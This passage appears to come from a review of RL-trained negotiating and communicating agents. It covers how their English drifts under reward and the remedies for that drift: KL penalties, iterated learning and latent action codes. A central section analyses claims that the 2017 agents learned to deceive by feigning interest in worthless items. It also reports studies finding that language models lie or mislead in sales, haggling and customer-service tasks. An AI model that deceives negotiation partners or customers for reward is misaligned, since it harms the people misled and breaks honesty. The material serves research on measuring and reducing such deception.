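|---|---|---|
| None, neither agent trained further | 27.18 | 16.30 |
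| None, only the receiver trained further | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Task reward only | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Task reward + picture score | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| Task reward + language score (Wikipedia) | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| Task reward + language score (captions) | 25.05 | 27.66 |
| Task reward + language score (captions) + picture score | 26.24 | 27.86 |

With task reward alone, the agents got much better at producing German, but the quality of the English passed between them fell by more than half. Adding the language score recovered most of that loss, especially when the language model had trained on MS COCO picture captions, which resemble those in the game. It also improved the German, so in this game the agents did not have to give up task performance to keep their English.

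The language score brought back the small words that make a sentence grammatical, but did little for the words that carry most of the meaning. When the human translation contained "to", the sender trained only on the task produced it 22% of the time, and the language score raised this to 55%. The figure for nouns rose only from 38% to 39%, and for adjectives it fell from 32% to 21%. The picture score raised nouns to 43% and adjectives to 33%, and Lee and colleagues saw no substitutions like "punk" when they used both scores. The overall gain from the picture score was only one or two BLEU points, about as large as the variation between training runs in some conditions, although it passed their significance tests.

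### Penalising distance from the starting model

Another remedy compares the agent with its own earlier self. The researchers keep a frozen copy of the imitation model, $p_0$, and subtract a penalty when the agent's probabilities move away from it. In its usual form, the training target is

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\theta}\Big[\, r(x) - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_0(x)} \Big] \;=\; \max_\theta \; \Big( \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\theta}[\,r(x)\,] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_0) \Big)$$

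The last term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero when the agent behaves exactly like the starting model.

As an invented example, suppose $\beta$ is 0.5 and the starting model would send a certain garbled message once in a million times. If training raises that probability to one half, the penalty each time the agent sends the message is $0.5 \times \ln(500{,}000)$, or about 6.6 points. In a game with a maximum of 10 points, the message would rarely gain enough to offset that. If the starting model would send a blunt demand in good English 5% of the time, raising that probability to one half brings a penalty of only $0.5 \times \ln(10)$, or about 1.2 points. The penalty therefore discourages gibberish much more strongly than hard bargaining, provided that some people in the training data bargained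 hard.

Splitting the logarithm shows how this relates to the language score:

$$r(x) + \beta \log p_0(x) - \beta \log p_\theta(x)$$

The middle term is a language score from the starting model, and the last term rewards the agent for varying its messages. The starting model also takes the task as input. Lee and colleagues' language model could score only how likely a sentence was as English, whereas a captioning model can score how likely it is as a description of a given picture. The penalty can therefore limit drift in meaning as well as in grammar.

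Lazaridou and colleagues tested such a penalty on a speaker that had first learned to caption pictures. The table gives results for pairs of similar scenes, where guessing would be right half the time. They collected 400 human judgements for each speaker. The last column gives the log-probability of the speaker's messages under a separate language model, and numbers closer to zero mean more ordinary English.

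| Speaker | Correct, listener trained with it | Correct, human listener | Log-probability of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captioning only | 77% | 78% | −8.6 |
| Captioning, then reward, no penalty | 82% | 62% | −442.0 |
| Captioning, then reward, with penalty | 79% | 69% | −11.8 |
| Captioning and reward together | 90% | 69% | −10.7 |
| Frozen captioning model, reward only for choosing a caption | 83% | 86% | −10.0 |
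| Reward only, no English to start from | 98% | 50% | not reported |

Without the penalty, the speaker produced messages such as "it is camping camping", with the last word repeated many times. With it, the speaker described the same scene as "mike is sitting on the tent", which is grammatical but puts Mike in the wrong place. People understood the penalised speaker better than the unpenalised one, but not as well as the captioning model that had no reward training. Reward training similarly raised the 2017 negotiators' agreement rate slightly against the imitation model but lowered it with people.

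The speaker that started without English did best with its own listener, but people could only guess what it meant. An agent's success with a partner that learns alongside it is therefore a poor guide to its success with people.

### Human examples and seeded iterated learning

Lewis and colleagues had used another method, which was to keep returning to the human data. A common version adds the two training losses together at every step:

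$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{imitation}}$$

The first term falls as the agent does better at the task, and the second falls as it predicts human examples better. The 2017 training used the same idea but alternated between the two kinds of update instead of adding them. The weight $\alpha$ creates a trade-off. When Lu and colleagues used the combined loss in the translation game, a weight of 0.1 raised the German score by 11.8 BLEU points but let the English drift. Weights of 1 and 5 stopped the drift but reduced the gain in German.

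Their alternative, seeded iterated learning, uses human text only to create the starting model. After that it repeats the following cycle:

1. Copy the current agent, the student, to make a teacher.
2. Train the teacher and its partner on the task for a short period.
3. Have the teacher write its most probable message for many training scenarios.
4. Train the student to imitate those messages for a limited number of steps.
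5. Train the student's partner to respond to the student's new messages, and start again.

The method adapts a theory about how human languages stay regular as each generation learns from the one before. A student trained only briefly should learn regular patterns more easily than the teacher's irregularities. Because it has already been trained on English, English patterns are the easiest for it to keep. Keeping the task training in step 2 short also matters, because a teacher trained for too long has already drifted by the time the student copies it.

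In the translation game, ordinary task training raised the German score by 11.3 points and lowered the English score by 10.2. Lu and colleagues passed the error signal back through the words instead of using REINFORCE, so drift does not depend on that algorithm. Capping message length reduced the drop in the English score to 6.0 points. Seeded iterated learning raised the German score by 12.6 points and kept the English score at its starting level.

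Two checks support the explanation. After most rounds of imitation, a separate language model assigned a higher probability to the student's English than to the teacher's, so imitation filtered out some oddities. When Lu and colleagues stopped the cycle partway and continued with ordinary task training, the English score fell sharply while the German score kept rising. The method preserved the meaning of the English messages but did not improve it, since a program that had to find the right picture from the message did about as well after training as before.

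In a follow-up, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) found weaknesses in both approaches. When they mixed in human examples, the English score held up for about 150,000 steps, then collapsed, and a larger $\alpha$ only delayed this. The collapse came just as the two losses began to push the network in opposite directions. One possible reason is that the human examples were translated talks, whereas the game used picture captions. The 2017 negotiators would have been less prone to this problem because their human examples came from the same bargaining game and their training was much shorter.

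Seeded iterated learning did not collapse, but its agents became worse at predicting what people write. Lu and colleagues then combined the methods by giving the teacher human examples during its task training. The combination avoided collapse and ended with the highest English score. It also predicted human text better than seeded iterated learning, though not as well as simple mixing.

### Freezing the language and freezing the partner

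In the reference game, people best understood the speaker whose English stayed fixed during reward training. Lazaridou and colleagues froze the captioning model, drew 20 captions from it for each scene, and used reward only to train a separate component that chose which caption to send. Rollouts in 2017 worked in much the same way. Yarats and Lewis had also separated the choice of move from its wording, by using learned codes for moves.

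Even when the language is frozen, agents can still drift in how they use it. In another experiment, the speaker chose among captions that people had written for the target scene, so every message was fluent and true. When training changed only the component that chose the caption, the listener trained with the speaker was right 88% of the time and people were right 92% of the time. When training could also change how both agents processed the pictures, the listener's accuracy rose to 96% and people's fell to 88%. The listener's gain came from conventions between the two agents, such as the one about Mike's hat.

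Freezing the partner addresses this directly. Lazaridou and colleagues trained a listener on captions picked to tell the two scenes apart, froze it, and retrained their speakers against it. For the speaker with the KL penalty, success with people rose from 69% to 75%. One of the speakers that chose among captions improved from 81% to 86%, while another barely changed. A speaker that mixed captioning with reward fell from 71% to 68%.

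An agent trained with a frozen partner can still learn behavior that works on that partner but not on people. The speaker that reached 86% accuracy with people reached 93% with the frozen listener, so some of what it learned probably worked only on that listener. Similarly, the 2017 agents' repeated demands were in good English and worked on a frozen imitation model, but people walked away from them.

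## Whether the agents deceived anyone

Lewis and colleagues reported in 2017 that their agents had "learnt to deceive" without being designed to. They described "numerous cases" of one tactic, in which an agent shows interest in objects that are worth nothing to it and later gives them up as if making a concession. The dialogues they published follow this pattern, but they do not establish that the agents learned it from pursuing reward, or that it misled anyone.

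### The two published dialogues

In the paper's example, a person and the combined agent, which used both RL and rollouts, divided four books, two hats and a ball. Each hat was worth 5 points to the agent, and the books and ball were worth nothing to it. Each book was worth 1 point to the person, each hat 2 and the ball 2.

The agent first offered the person the ball and asked for everything else. The person refused, saying that the ball was "not going to give me anything". The agent replied that it needed the hats and that the person could have the rest, and the person accepted.

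| Division | Agent scores | Person scores |
|---|---|---|
| Opening offer: the person gets the ball | 10 | 2 |
| Final deal: the person gets the books and the ball | 10 | 6 |
| Not proposed: one hat each, and the person gets the rest | 5 | 8 |

In its second offer, the agent gave up four books, which were worth nothing to it and 4 points to the person. According to the paper's caption, the agent's initial interest in the books allowed it to compromise and still get the maximum score. If the person had known that the agent valued only the hats, they might have held out for one, which would have given them 2 more points.

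Nothing the agent wrote was false. Its opening message was an offer, which does not state what anything is worth, and the agent did need the hats. The only statement that conflicts with the recorded values is the person's, because the ball was worth 2 points to them. The agent had enough information to infer that the ball was worth something to the person, since every type of object has value to at least one player and the ball was worth nothing to the agent. Nobody tested whether the network had learned to use this rule.

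The second example is in Lewis and colleagues' slides, under the heading "Models apparently deliberately deceptive". A single object is worth 10 points to the agent, and everything else is worth nothing. One player asks for the ball and two hats, and the other says it needs the book and three hats. The first player agrees and takes the ball and one hat. On the most natural reading, the first player is the agent, which gives up a worthless hat and keeps the ball, worth all 10 points. If the agent is instead the other player, it still asks for worthless hats, because there are several hats and they cannot be worth 10 points each.

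This wording comes closer to a false statement. "I would like the ball and two hats" expresses a preference, and the agent's values gave it no preference for hats. But players of this game also use "I would like" to begin an offer, as a shopper who would gladly pay less might say "I'd like to pay twenty."

### Gaps in the evidence

Lewis and colleagues report "numerous cases" of the tactic but do not say how many dialogues they searched, how many contained it, or how often the imitation agent and the human players used it. At least one person in the training data did use it, the player who claimed to love basketball and reading but mainly wanted the hat.

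Descriptions of the training data also differ. Lewis and colleagues call the human players "generally honest". In *Emergent Deception from Semi-Cooperative Negotiations*, a 2023 hackathon report, Elias, Liu and Wang say the data included many deceptive examples. Neither group says how many. If feigned interest was common among the human players, an agent could have learned it by imitation alone.

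A simpler habit would produce the same pattern. Many people open by asking for nearly everything, whatever the items are worth to them, and then lower their demands. An agent that copied this habit would appear to feign interest whenever an item type it asked for was worth nothing to it. It would make the same opening demand if the books were worth 3 points each, when nobody would call the demand deceptive.

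Another problem is that the paper's example shows the combined agent, so we can't tell from it whether the tactic came from RL, rollouts, or the imitation training that all four agents shared.

Finally, nobody asked the human partners what they believed. The person in the paper's example may have concluded that the agent valued the books. Or they may have accepted because 6 points looked good after an offer worth 2, without forming any false belief about the agent's values.

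### Why pursuing reward could favour the tactic

Lewis and colleagues give a reason to expect deception from an agent that plans. If most people in the training data were honest, the imitation model gives deceptive messages a low probability and rarely sends them. But a deceptive message may earn more points, and an agent that ranks messages by expected points would then choose it.

The effect could be large. If a share $q$ of the network's messages feign interest, the chance that at least one of the planner's 10 candidates does so is

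$$1 - (1 - q)^{10}$$

If $q$ is 5%, at least one candidate feigns interest in 40% of turns. If the planner always ranked such a message highest, feigned interest would rise from 5% of messages to 40%, with no change to the network's weights. The planner would be selecting something that some people already did and making it common, without learning anything new.

RL is a less likely source of the opening demand because it acted mainly on the last few messages of a dialogue. It could still have shaped the later concession.

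This argument shows that planning would favour asking for too much, but not that such demands would work by creating a false belief. In the paper's example, any deal that included both hats was worth 10 points to the agent. If the agent opens by demanding the books and the hats, it gets such a deal whether the partner accepts or bargains it down to the hats. If it opens by demanding only the hats, it has nothing to concede. The planner could therefore choose the larger demand simply because it leaves room to bargain. The simulated partner also gave in to large demands more readily than people did, which would have further raised the estimated value of those demands.

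### Two definitions of deception

Whether this counts as deception depends partly on the definition. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), a study of language models as customer-service agents, cites two definitions that lead to different answers here.

Ward and colleagues (2023) define deception, roughly, as intentionally causing another agent to believe something false that the deceiver does not believe. They express this using structural causal games, which are diagrams of how each player's decisions depend on what that player observes and how those decisions affect the outcome. On this kind of account, an agent intends an effect if the effect helps explain its choice, so that it might have chosen differently if the effect had been certain to happen anyway.

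In the dialogue about the books, if the agent would have made the same opening demand to someone who already believed it valued them, it did not make the demand to create that belief. The planner does not explicitly represent what the partner believes, although it might track those beliefs indirectly, since they affect what the partner says next. The published dialogue does not show whether the agent made the demand to create the belief, so deception is unproven on this definition.

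A 2024 survey by Park and colleagues defines deception without reference to intention, as the systematic production of false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. The agent in the example was pursuing points, which is such an outcome. But one dialogue cannot show that an effect is systematic, and there is no record that its partner formed a false belief. This definition is easier to meet in principle because it does not require evidence about how the agent chose its messages, but it does require repeated measurements of what partners believed, which nobody made in 2017.

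The survey by Park and colleagues nevertheless lists the 2017 agents among systems that learned to misrepresent their preferences in negotiation. It also discusses Cicero, Meta's agent for the board game Diplomacy, whose honesty is disputed too. Elias and colleagues likewise treat the 2017 finding as established. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) are more careful, noting that the early work on learned negotiators, including the 2017 paper, did not audit honesty.

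One way to measure false beliefs comes from Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*. They compare what a listener believes before and after a conversation with the truth:

$$R = \frac{1}{n}\Big(\lVert \phi - b_n \rVert_1 - \lVert \phi - b_0 \rVert_1\Big)$$

Here $\phi$ is a list of facts, each marked 1 if true and 0 if false. $b_0$ and $b_n$ are the probabilities the listener gives those facts before and after the speaker's $n$ messages, and the double bars denote the sum of the errors. A positive score means the listener ended further from the truth. In the experiments, a language model estimates the listener's beliefs. The score correlated at 0.79 with people's ratings of how deceptive 60 dialogues were, compared with 0.58 to 0.74 for four other measures.

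This measure can be applied to the dialogue about the books using three possible facts: that the agent values the books, that it values the hats, and that it values the ball. Only the one about the hats is true. If, for illustration, the person initially gives each a probability of 50%, the errors add up to 1.5.

| Moment | Agent values books | Agent values hats | Agent values the ball | Total error |
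|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the chat | 50% | 50% | 50% | 1.5 |
| After the opening offer | 80% | 80% | 30% | 1.3 |
| After the second offer | 30% | 95% | 20% | 0.55 |

The opening offer misleads the person about the books, but the second offer largely corrects this, and the person ends up knowing more about the agent's values than at the start. The measure would therefore count the conversation as informative. The person's only lasting false belief could be that the agent sacrificed something by giving up the books. To detect feigned concessions, a researcher would have to include that belief in the list of facts.

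### Measured effects of reward on honesty

Newer studies have measured honesty before and after training large language models for commercial reward. El and Zou (2025) trained models to write sales pitches in *Moloch's Bargain*, and Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a model to haggle over prices. Abdulhai and colleagues trained one to persuade buyers to view a house, and *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* covers training agents to save a company money. Their measures of honesty differ too much for the results to be averaged.

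| Task and model | Measure | Before training | After training for reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales pitches, Qwen3-8B | Pitches that misrepresent the product | 0.91% | 1.27% to 1.43% |
| Sales pitches, Llama-3.1-8B | Same | 2.28% | 2.41% to 2.60% |
| Haggling, Qwen3-8B | Honesty score from 0 to 4 | About 2.0 | Lower by 0.35 as buyer, by 0.44 to 0.72 as seller |
| House viewing, Llama-3.1-8B | False-belief score, rescaled to 0 to 1 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
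| Customer service, Llama-3.1-8B | Conversations with a lie | 51% | 50% to 53% |
| Customer service, Qwen3.5-27B | Same | 21% | 23% to 25% |

The haggling study gives the clearest evidence that reward training reduces honesty, and is the closest to the 2017 setup. A buyer and a seller each have a private price limit, and in each round both send a message and a price. Miceli-Barone and colleagues rewarded the model for its share of the available gain while its partner stayed fixed. Another language model, GPT-5.2, rated how truthful the trained player was about its own limit. The score fell for both roles and under both RL methods tested, GRPO and CISPO. Scores from a judge in a different model family also fell.

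On the honesty scale, 2 means withholding information without lying, 1 means saying something misleading but technically true, and 0 means lying outright. The trained models moved from withholding towards misleading, but the scores do not show how many of their statements were false. Some of the fall in scores may also reflect tougher offers, because the judge saw the prices as well as the messages. In one published comparison, a model's messages were almost the same bland pleasantries before and after training, while its prices had become much more aggressive.

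Miceli-Barone and colleagues also checked how much the messages mattered by removing them. With messages, the buyer that had trained with CISPO paid on average 22% of the available gain less than an even split. Without them, its advantage fell to 1%. The buyer that had trained with GRPO had an advantage of about 15% with or without messages, in the same condition. Words therefore seem to have earned money for one trained buyer but not for the other. (This does not show that the profitable words were false.)

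The judge may also be unreliable. One researcher rated 20 negotiations by hand, many of them picked because the automated judges disagreed. GPT-5.2 gave exactly the same rating as the researcher only 27% of the time. The human ratings were harsher on average, so the judge may have understated dishonesty. However, two judges ranked the study's 16 experiments by average honesty in nearly the same order, which supports the direction of the result more than its size.

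El and Zou asked simulated customers to choose between two pitches for the same product. They then trained the model to imitate the pitches that most customers preferred, and in one version also to predict the customers' comments. One trained model claimed that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description did not mention. Their abstract reports that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but those two figures come from different versions of the training. The version that increased sales by 6.3% raised misrepresentation by 5.7%, and the version that raised misrepresentation by 14.0% increased sales by 5.9%.

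The test used 1,024 products, so if each model wrote one pitch per product, misleading pitches rose only from about 9 to at most 15 for Qwen and from about 23 to at most 27 for Llama. Chance could easily produce differences of this size. El and Zou ran the judge three times on the pitches, but that checks the judge's consistency, not whether another set of products would give the same result. Qwen also had the larger relative rise in misrepresentation although its sales barely improved, which doesn't fit well with the idea that deception drove the sales. The study found larger changes outside sales. Qwen's rate of disinformation in social media posts rose from 1.7% to as much as 4.8%, while Llama's fell from 7.8% to as little as 5.5%.

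The customer-service experiments have the strictest definition of a lie. Before each conversation, the model has to show that it knows what the customer is owed, so a false statement is hard to attribute to ignorance. It then speaks to the customer under a private instruction that tells it to protect the company's money but does not mention lying. Llama lied in 51% of these conversations before any further training, and rewarding it for outcomes that favoured the company did not clearly change that rate.

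However, the RL run lasted only 50 steps, and there were few successes to learn from because only 10% of the untrained model's conversations ended in the company's favor. A longer run might have had more effect. Training the model to imitate conversations in which customers received what they were owed cut the rate to 40%, a reduction that is unlikely to be due to chance. That reward depended on what the customer received, not on whether the model's statements were true, so in this case a better goal improved honesty indirectly.

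The house-viewing result is weak evidence about the effect of successful reward training, because the model's task score fell from 0.52 to 0.40 when Abdulhai and colleagues trained it to maximise that score. Penalising false beliefs worked much better for honesty. Their best run with this penalty reduced the false-belief score from 0.42 to 0.11, also with a task score of 0.40. Imitating a filtered set of dialogues reduced the false-belief score only to 0.25, but left the task score at 0.52.

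### What models do without bargaining training

Some language models deceive often before they are trained to bargain, which complicates the idea that reward creates deception. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) ran ready-made language models through negotiation exercises from business-school courses. They report lie rates of about 40% for Gemini-3-Pro, 34% for GPT-5.2 and 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, while xAI's models had rates in the single digits or low double digits. *Evolving Deception* (2026) reports deception rates above 0.84 in a bidding game before the agents began to improve themselves through competition. These models had no training for the bargaining tasks, but their developers had trained them in other ways that may have affected their honesty.

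Agents can also feign interest without practising for points. Elias and colleagues had language models such as GPT-4 play Deal or No Deal and found examples of them feigning interest in worthless objects, although the instructions had not suggested it. Like the 2017 paper, their report does not say how often this happened.

In their other experiment, they tested whether deception increases an agent's reward by telling some agents that they could misrepresent their values. These agents earned 0.71 of the maximum when they moved first, compared with 0.65 for agents without this instruction. When they moved second, they earned 0.48, compared with 0.45. These gains are small and reported without margins of error, and other agents told to maximise their own reward by any means also reached 0.71 when moving first.

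Abdulhai and colleagues also tested eight language models on Deal or No Deal. The models' average false-belief scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.48 without any instruction to deceive. Telling models to pursue the task's goal markedly reduced the scores in this game, which suggests that pursuing points does not always encourage deception. However, instructions are a weaker intervention than reward training, and the scores do not measure feigned interest separately.

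### An experiment that could settle the question

Researchers could test the 2017 claim directly, because Lewis and colleagues released their code and the human dialogues. Every dialogue comes with the players' private values, so a program could first count the cases in which a player asks for a type of object that is worth nothing to them and later gives it up. Comparing the counts for the human players and all four agents in the same scenarios would show whether the tactic became more common with RL, with rollouts or with both. If the tactic's true rate were 10% in one agent and 20% in another, about 200 dialogues for each agent would usually be enough to detect the difference.

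The next step would be to change only the agent's values. In the dialogue about the books, for example, researchers could run the same opening many times with the books worth nothing to the agent and many times with them worth 1 point each, reducing the value of the hats to keep the total at 10. If the agent demands the books equally often in both cases, it is probably using a general opening, but if it demands them more often when they are worthless, it has learned an opening that depends on its values.

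Researchers could change the training in two ways to help tell whether feigned interest is a copied habit or a learned tactic. They could remove every dialogue with feigned interest from the human data before imitation training. They could also have the agent practise against two kinds of partner, one that gives more after receiving a concession and one that ignores concessions.

| Test | If the agent copied a habit | If the agent learned a tactic from reward |
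|---|---|---|
| Compare imitation with reward training | Similar rates | Higher rate after reward training |
| Remove feigned interest from the human data | The behaviour largely disappears | It returns during reward training |
| Vary how the practice partner responds to concessions | Little difference | More common with the partner that rewards concessions |

The results could fall between these columns. Rollouts in particular might make a habit copied from people more common without producing it from scratch. If so, removing the human examples would leave the planner with few such messages to choose from.

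None of these tests would show that anyone was deceived. To show that, researchers would need to have people play against the agent and guess, just before accepting or refusing a deal, what each object is worth to it. They would pay players for accurate guesses. Some players would see the agent's usual opening, and others would see an honest one that asks only for the hats. If the usual opening made players overestimate how much the books were worth to the agent, it created a false belief. If those players also accepted worse deals, they lost points because of that belief. Researchers should also ask players whether they think the agent sacrificed anything when it gave up the books, since players could still wrongly believe this after the agent's offers had shown which objects it wanted.

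## Learned codes for moves, 2017 to 2019

The 2017 agents chose their moves word by word as they wrote, so when RL changed their decisions about the deal, it could change their English too. Six months after the first paper, Yarats and Lewis proposed an agent that first picks a code for its next move and then turns the code into words. RL changes only how the agent picks the code. The network learns the codes from the human dialogues, so nobody has to label the moves.

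Zhao, Xie and Eskenazi (2019) developed the idea further in *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents* and called these codes latent actions. In both papers, the agents' English stayed much closer to human English during RL. There is much weaker evidence that the agents bargained in a way people would accept.

### Codes that predict what comes next

Earlier dialogue models had learned codes that helped reconstruct the message. Such codes tend to group messages by wording, which works badly in a bargaining game. "I need the hat and one ball" and "I need the hat and two balls" are nearly the same sentence but propose different deals, while "You can have the balls" and "I'll take the books and the hat" share almost no words but propose the same deal.

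Yarats and Lewis therefore chose codes by what happens after a message. For each pool of objects, the network learns 50 codes as follows:

1. An encoder reads a message and gives each of the 50 codes a probability.
2. A second network sees only the codes of the messages so far, not their words. From these it predicts the next message and the deal that the players would reach if the chat stopped there.
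3. For each message, the training procedure tries all 50 codes and keeps the one that gives the best predictions, taking the encoder's probabilities into account. It then adjusts both networks to fit that choice.

In symbols, the code for message $x_t$ is

$$z_t^* = \arg\max_z \; p(x_{t+1},\, a_t \mid z,\, z_{<t})\; p(z \mid x_t)$$

where $x_{t+1}$ is the next message and $a_t$ is the predicted deal. Because the second network has nothing but the codes to work from, each code has to carry whatever matters about its message for the rest of the negotiation.

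The negotiating agent consists of two further networks. A word generator learns to write the human player's message from its code and the dialogue so far. A code chooser learns to predict the code from the dialogue and the player's private values. The word generator isn't given those values, so it depends heavily on the code for information about the agent's goals.

In one sample with two books, a hat and two balls to divide, a single code produced two messages proposing the same deal. One said "i would like the hat and 1 book", and the other refused to give up the hat but offered a book and both balls. But when the researchers learned codes from the messages themselves, one code covered a demand for the books and the hat as well as an offer to give the hat away.

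### A gain from imitation alone

The codes helped even before any reinforcement learning. Yarats and Lewis had each model play 1,000 negotiations against a word-by-word model much like the 2017 imitation agent.

| Model, trained only to imitate | Perplexity on human test dialogues | Score against the word-by-word model |
|---|---|---|
| Word by word | 5.47 | 5.33 |
| Separate levels for words and messages, no codes | 5.21 | 5.37 |
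| Codes learned from the message itself | 5.46 | 4.68 |
| Codes learned from what follows | 5.24 | 6.75 |

The last model scored 1.4 points higher than the word-by-word model, and both were trained on the same human dialogues. Codes learned from the message itself (third row) made the agent worse than having no codes, so having codes was not enough to improve it.

Part of the gain probably comes from agreeing less readily. A model that chooses a code first can treat a counter-offer as one option, however many ways there are to phrase it, which should make it less biased towards accepting than the word-by-word model. In 1,000 dialogues between the code model and the two-level model without codes, the code model sent a bare "deal", "ok" or similar 245 times and the other model 815 times. About 60% of the code model's distinct messages did not appear in the training data, compared with 18% for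 the other model. The code model contradicted itself within a message more often, though still rarely (23 times against 11).

The code model averaged 5.08 against what appears to be a copy of itself, no better than the 5.33 that two word-by-word models averaged against each other. Its advantage over the word-by-word model may therefore have come largely at that model's expense rather than from better deals for both sides, but the paper does not give the partner's scores.

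The codes also improved planning. In 2017 the planner drew 10 candidate messages, but several could be paraphrases of the same offer, so comparing them was of little use. Yarats and Lewis instead took the most probable distinct codes and wrote one message for each. This method scored 8.41 against the code model without planning, compared with 7.81 for ordinary rollouts.

The improved planner could still be stubborn. In one published dialogue between two planning agents, one agent valued the book at 9 points, the hat at 1 and the balls at 0. It truthfully told its partner that the balls were worthless to it, and asked for the book and the hat. When the partner insisted on the hat, the agent answered "Then no deal." It eventually gave way and took the book for 9 points, after threatening to lose all 9 to gain 1 more.

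### Reward on the choice of code

Yarats and Lewis compared three kinds of RL training. The first applied RL to the whole network, the second did the same but interleaved imitation updates as in 2017, and the third changed only the code chooser. The agent reached high scores when RL could change the whole network, but it became much worse at predicting human text. Changing only the code chooser also raised scores, and perplexity stayed low.

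The agent with RL on the code chooser also repeated messages less often. It sent an identical message twice in 1% of its dialogues, compared with 12% for the agent trained with the 2017 method. This comparison favours the code model because it counts only exact repeats. An agent that words the same code differently each time can keep making the same demand, as Lewis and colleagues reported in 2017 that their agents did, without repeating a message.

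The human study by Yarats and Lewis should be a better test. The code model with RL averaged 6.26 points against people, compared with 6.01 for the word-by-word model with RL and 5.30 for the word-by-word model without RL.

These scores probably leave out negotiations that ended without a deal, because the human pairs' average is too high to include them at the usual agreement rate. But the paper defines the reward as zero when the two records conflict, and its simulated scores seem to follow that rule. The simulated score of 5.33 is close to the 5.4 that two imitation agents averaged in 2017 with failures included.

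If the failures are missing, the apparent benefit of RL could vanish. The 2017 agreement rates with people provide a rough check on the two word-by-word models:

$$\text{Imitation: } 0.765 \times 5.30 \approx 4.05 \qquad\qquad \text{RL: } 0.673 \times 6.01 \approx 4.04$$

On these assumptions, RL produced no overall gain. The code model with RL would have done better than both if it reached a deal more than 65% of the time, which is plausible but unknown.

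The 0.25-point gap between the two agents with RL is also small. The study's 1,415 dialogues covered six agents and the human pairs, so each may have had about 200. Chance could easily produce a gap that small, judging by the uncertainty Chawla and colleagues later reported for nearly 100 dialogues. The study therefore gives little reason to think people fared differently with the code model than with the word-by-word model.

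### One decision per turn

Zhao and colleagues wanted codes that could cover conversations more complicated than negotiations over how to divide a few objects. Their best bargaining agent describes each move with 10 variables, each of which can take 20 values, so there are $20^{10}$, or about 10 trillion, possible combinations. Yarats and Lewis used 50 codes for each pool of objects.

They also stressed a second advantage of codes, which is that RL has far fewer decisions to evaluate. In word-by-word RL, the update adds up a term for every word $w_{tj}$ in every turn $t$:

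$$\sum_t \sum_j R_{tj}\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(w_{tj} \mid w_{t,<j},\, c_t)$$

With latent actions, it has one term per turn:

$$\sum_t R_t\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(z_t \mid c_t)$$

Here $c_t$ is the dialogue so far, $z_t$ is the code, and $R$ is the credit that each choice receives from the final score. In this game, a human player typically writes about 25 words over three or four turns. An agent that learns from the final score must work out which of its choices mattered, which is easier with four codes than with 25 words.

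The change also gives more credit to the opening. In the earlier example of a 50-word dialogue that scored 3 points above average, the first word got a credit of only about 0.2. If the agent makes four choices and the discount of 0.95 applies once per choice, the first choice gets $3 \times 0.95^3$, or about 2.6. RL can then change the opening offer almost as strongly as the final reply.

The network first learns its codes by imitation. It picks a code from the dialogue so far, and a decoder, the part that writes the words, learns to produce the human reply from that code. Zhao and colleagues maximise

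$$\mathbb{E}_{p(z \mid c)}\big[\log p(x \mid z)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p(z \mid c)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The first term rewards codes from which the decoder can produce the human reply $x$. The second keeps the choice of code from becoming too certain by pulling it towards $p(z)$, which gives every code equal probability. This matters during RL, because an agent that always picks the same code in a given situation cannot learn whether another would score higher. Adding the second term with a weight $\beta$ of only 0.01 raised the best score after RL from 4.23 to 7.27.

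Two other designs worked less well. In one, a helper network used the human reply to pick the code during training. The decoder was therefore never trained on codes picked without the reply, the only kind available in a real conversation, and perplexity rose to 80 or far higher. In the other, codes were points in a continuous space instead of choices from a list. RL on these codes was unstable, and the researchers suspect that it moved into regions of the space where the decoder had not been trained.

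### Reward against permitted perplexity

An agent can raise its score by abandoning English, so its score alone says little about whether the training worked. Zhao and colleagues proposed a plot that they call the language constrained reward curve. During RL they save the agent at regular checkpoints and record each checkpoint's perplexity on human text, $p_i$, and its average score, $R_i$. For each perplexity limit $x$, the curve gives the best score that stays within it:

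$$y(x) = \max_i R_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad p_i < x$$

As an invented example, suppose three checkpoints score 5, 7 and 7.5 points at perplexities of 5.5, 6.5 and 8. The curve is then at 5 points for a perplexity limit of 6, 7 points for a limit of 7, and 7.5 points for a limit of 9. A method whose curve rises early gains points while staying close to human text. Yarats and Lewis had already drawn this kind of plot for their own agents, without naming it.

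The table gives results for the best agents of each kind in Deal or No Deal. Both played against the same simulated partner, an imitation model. The last column shows the number of different messages each agent used across all test scenarios.

| Agent | Perplexity | Reward | Agreement rate | Distinct responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word by word, imitation | 5.23 | 3.75 | 59% | 109 |
| Latent actions, imitation | 5.35 | 2.65 | 41% | 58 |
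| Word by word, after RL | 8.23 | 7.61 | 86% | 5 |
| Latent actions, after RL | 6.14 | 7.27 | 87% | 202 |

The word-by-word agent finished with the higher reward, but its perplexity was 8.23 even though its training included one imitation update for every four RL updates. The latent-action agent came within 0.34 points of that reward with a perplexity of 6.14 and no imitation updates during RL. A perplexity limit of 7 would exclude the final word-by-word agent.

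The rise from 5.35 to 6.14 must come from which codes the agent picked, because the decoder stayed frozen and worked only from the code. It therefore probably doesn't reflect worse English. For the word-by-word agent, perplexity cannot distinguish a change of strategy from a loss of grammar, so the curve can't either. The curve is also based on the checkpoints that scored best in the test scenarios, which somewhat inflates the results for both methods.

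Before RL, the latent-action agent was clearly the weaker negotiator. This seems to contradict the gain Yarats and Lewis found, but the two papers learned their codes differently. Zhao and colleagues chose codes that help reproduce the human reply, much like the codes that scored only 4.68 in the earlier paper. Together, the results suggest that codes help imitation when they capture a message's consequences, and that even codes that don't capture them can be a good basis for RL.

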